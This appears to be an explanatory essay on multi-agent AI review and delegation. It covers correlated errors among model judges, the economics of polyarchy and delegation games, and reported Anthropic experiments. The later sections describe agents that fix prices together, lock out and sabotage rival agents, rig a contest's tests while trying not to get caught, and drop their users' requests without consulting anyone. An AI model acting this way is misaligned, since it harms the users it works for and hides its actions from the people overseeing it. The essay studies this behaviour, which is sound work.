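A principal who can't make each agent reliable can have several of them check the same work. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In their terms, a hierarchy requires approval at every level, while a polyarchy lets any member approve a project.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, independently of the others.

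| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two can approve | 99% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 2.8% |

A follow-up paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), makes the same point about committees of a fixed size. Requiring more members to agree lets fewer bad projects through but stops more good ones.

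The best approval rule depends on which mistake does more harm. With 90 good projects and ten bad ones, requiring both reviewers to approve rejects about 17 good projects and lets through 0.1 bad ones on average. Letting either reviewer approve rejects about one good project but lets through nearly two bad ones. Requiring both is better if a bad approval does more than nine times the harm of a wrongful rejection. That is probably true of an email to thousands of patients, but it isn't true of a change to a button's colour.

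These percentages assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, so all three miss the same 5% of faults. Each reviewer also misses another 5% independently, but all three rarely miss the same fault this way. Together they miss just over 5% of faults, about fifty times as many as the independent reviewers.

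| Reviewers | No shared misses | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If half of the reviewers' misses overlap, the second reviewer provides nearly all of the benefit, and eight more add almost nothing. Even if only one miss in ten is shared, three reviewers miss about ten times as many faults as three independent reviewers would.

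### How much do language models' mistakes overlap?

The figure of 60% agreement between models that are both wrong comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

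Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A principal who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

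That doesn't make better models worse reviewers. If three reviewers each missed 4% of faults and shared three quarters of those misses, together they would miss about 3%, which is still less than the 5% in the table.

For reviewers who only approve or reject, it matters most whether they fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

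9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best judge alone at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

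Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models happen to share. Reviewers of code might overlap less, because a program often either works or doesn't. But the overlap occurs on more than one kind of question. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. By the same formula, ten judges with a correlation of 0.37 would be worth 2.3 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.24 would be worth 3.2, so using different models adds the equivalent of about one independent judge.

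A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that some of the group gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and at least one of them answered correctly 98.4% of the time. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so a model with the right answer was often outvoted.

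A principal should therefore spend money on a different kind of check before adding a fourth or fifth model. If an ordinary program tests the work and catches half of the faults in the shared blind spot, it cuts the three reviewers' misses from 5% to about 2.5%, which no number of similar reviewers could do. Looking up the relevant statute would help the Colombian panel more than another opinion would. A person who checks a few cases without seeing the models' answers could also find faults that all the models miss.

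Similar behaviour weakens competition as well as review. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

### Faithful agents at war

Agents can also do damage by following their own instructions too faithfully. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. It ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

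Every model tested quickly assumed the others were deliberately obstructing it. Agents locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in victory by force or never settled, while Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. But Anthropic found no simple link between capability and the agents' behaviour, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

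Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study cases where each agent acts for its own principal. They treat control (an agent acting as its principal would want) as a separate requirement from cooperation among the agents. Either can fail because of conflicting preferences or limited capability. They measure an agent's capability by the share of the available gain it gets. If an agent could have earned anything from 0 to 50, given what the others did, and earned 40, its capability is 0.8.

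In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car cares about speed and comfort, and prefers the motorway whatever the other does. Both take it, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. Better control of the first car would solve the whole problem here, because its passenger would have preferred the beach road, and if the car took it, the payoffs would rise to 4 and 6.

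Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost everything they could have gained even if every agent perfectly shares its principal's preferences and acts on them skilfully. Suppose two companies' agents can each share a machine or seize it. If both share, each company gets a payoff of 99. If only one seizes it, that agent's company gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both try to seize it, each company gets 1. Whatever the other agent does, a faithful agent earns its company 1 more by seizing, so both agents seize and each company gets 1 instead of 99. Making the agents more obedient would not help, because each one already does what its own company wants.

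Agents can also cooperate in ways that weaken human control. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests. A person might well have approved the contest, but the agents didn't ask anyone. When agents have contradictory orders, they should probably stop and tell the people who gave the orders, since only those people can decide which one to withdraw.

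### What the economics leaves open

Economists' results about incentives usually describe an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Economists often can't say which equilibrium the agents will reach. Holmstrom's team bonus has at least two equilibria. In one, all ten agents work ten hours each. In another, nobody works, because a single agent would have to work 100 hours, at a cost of 10,000, to earn its bonus of 110.

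Even agents with identical interests can fail to coordinate. Two drivers who only want to avoid each other may not care who takes the beach road and who takes the motorway, but they have to choose different roads. People often have a custom for such cases. Two copies of one model may both choose the beach road, notice the problem and both switch to the motorway.

The theory also assumes that agents' aims stay the same, but a company can change the model behind all its agents overnight. Judging by the instructions alone, an economist would have said that Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 were playing the same game in Anthropic's language experiment, yet one mostly fought and the other nearly always made peace. The results about checking need fewer assumptions. If a blind spot hides 5% of faults from every reviewer, the panel will miss those faults whatever its members want, so a principal can rely on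 that prediction more than on one about the effect of bonuses.

A company can't learn much from standard tests about how a new model will behave in a group of agents. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 118 (23%) were presented as covering any of six features of work in organisations, such as divided authority or conflicting interests, and work with colleagues was almost absent. Before switching models, a company should therefore test the whole group again, including what its agents do when two of them get incompatible orders.
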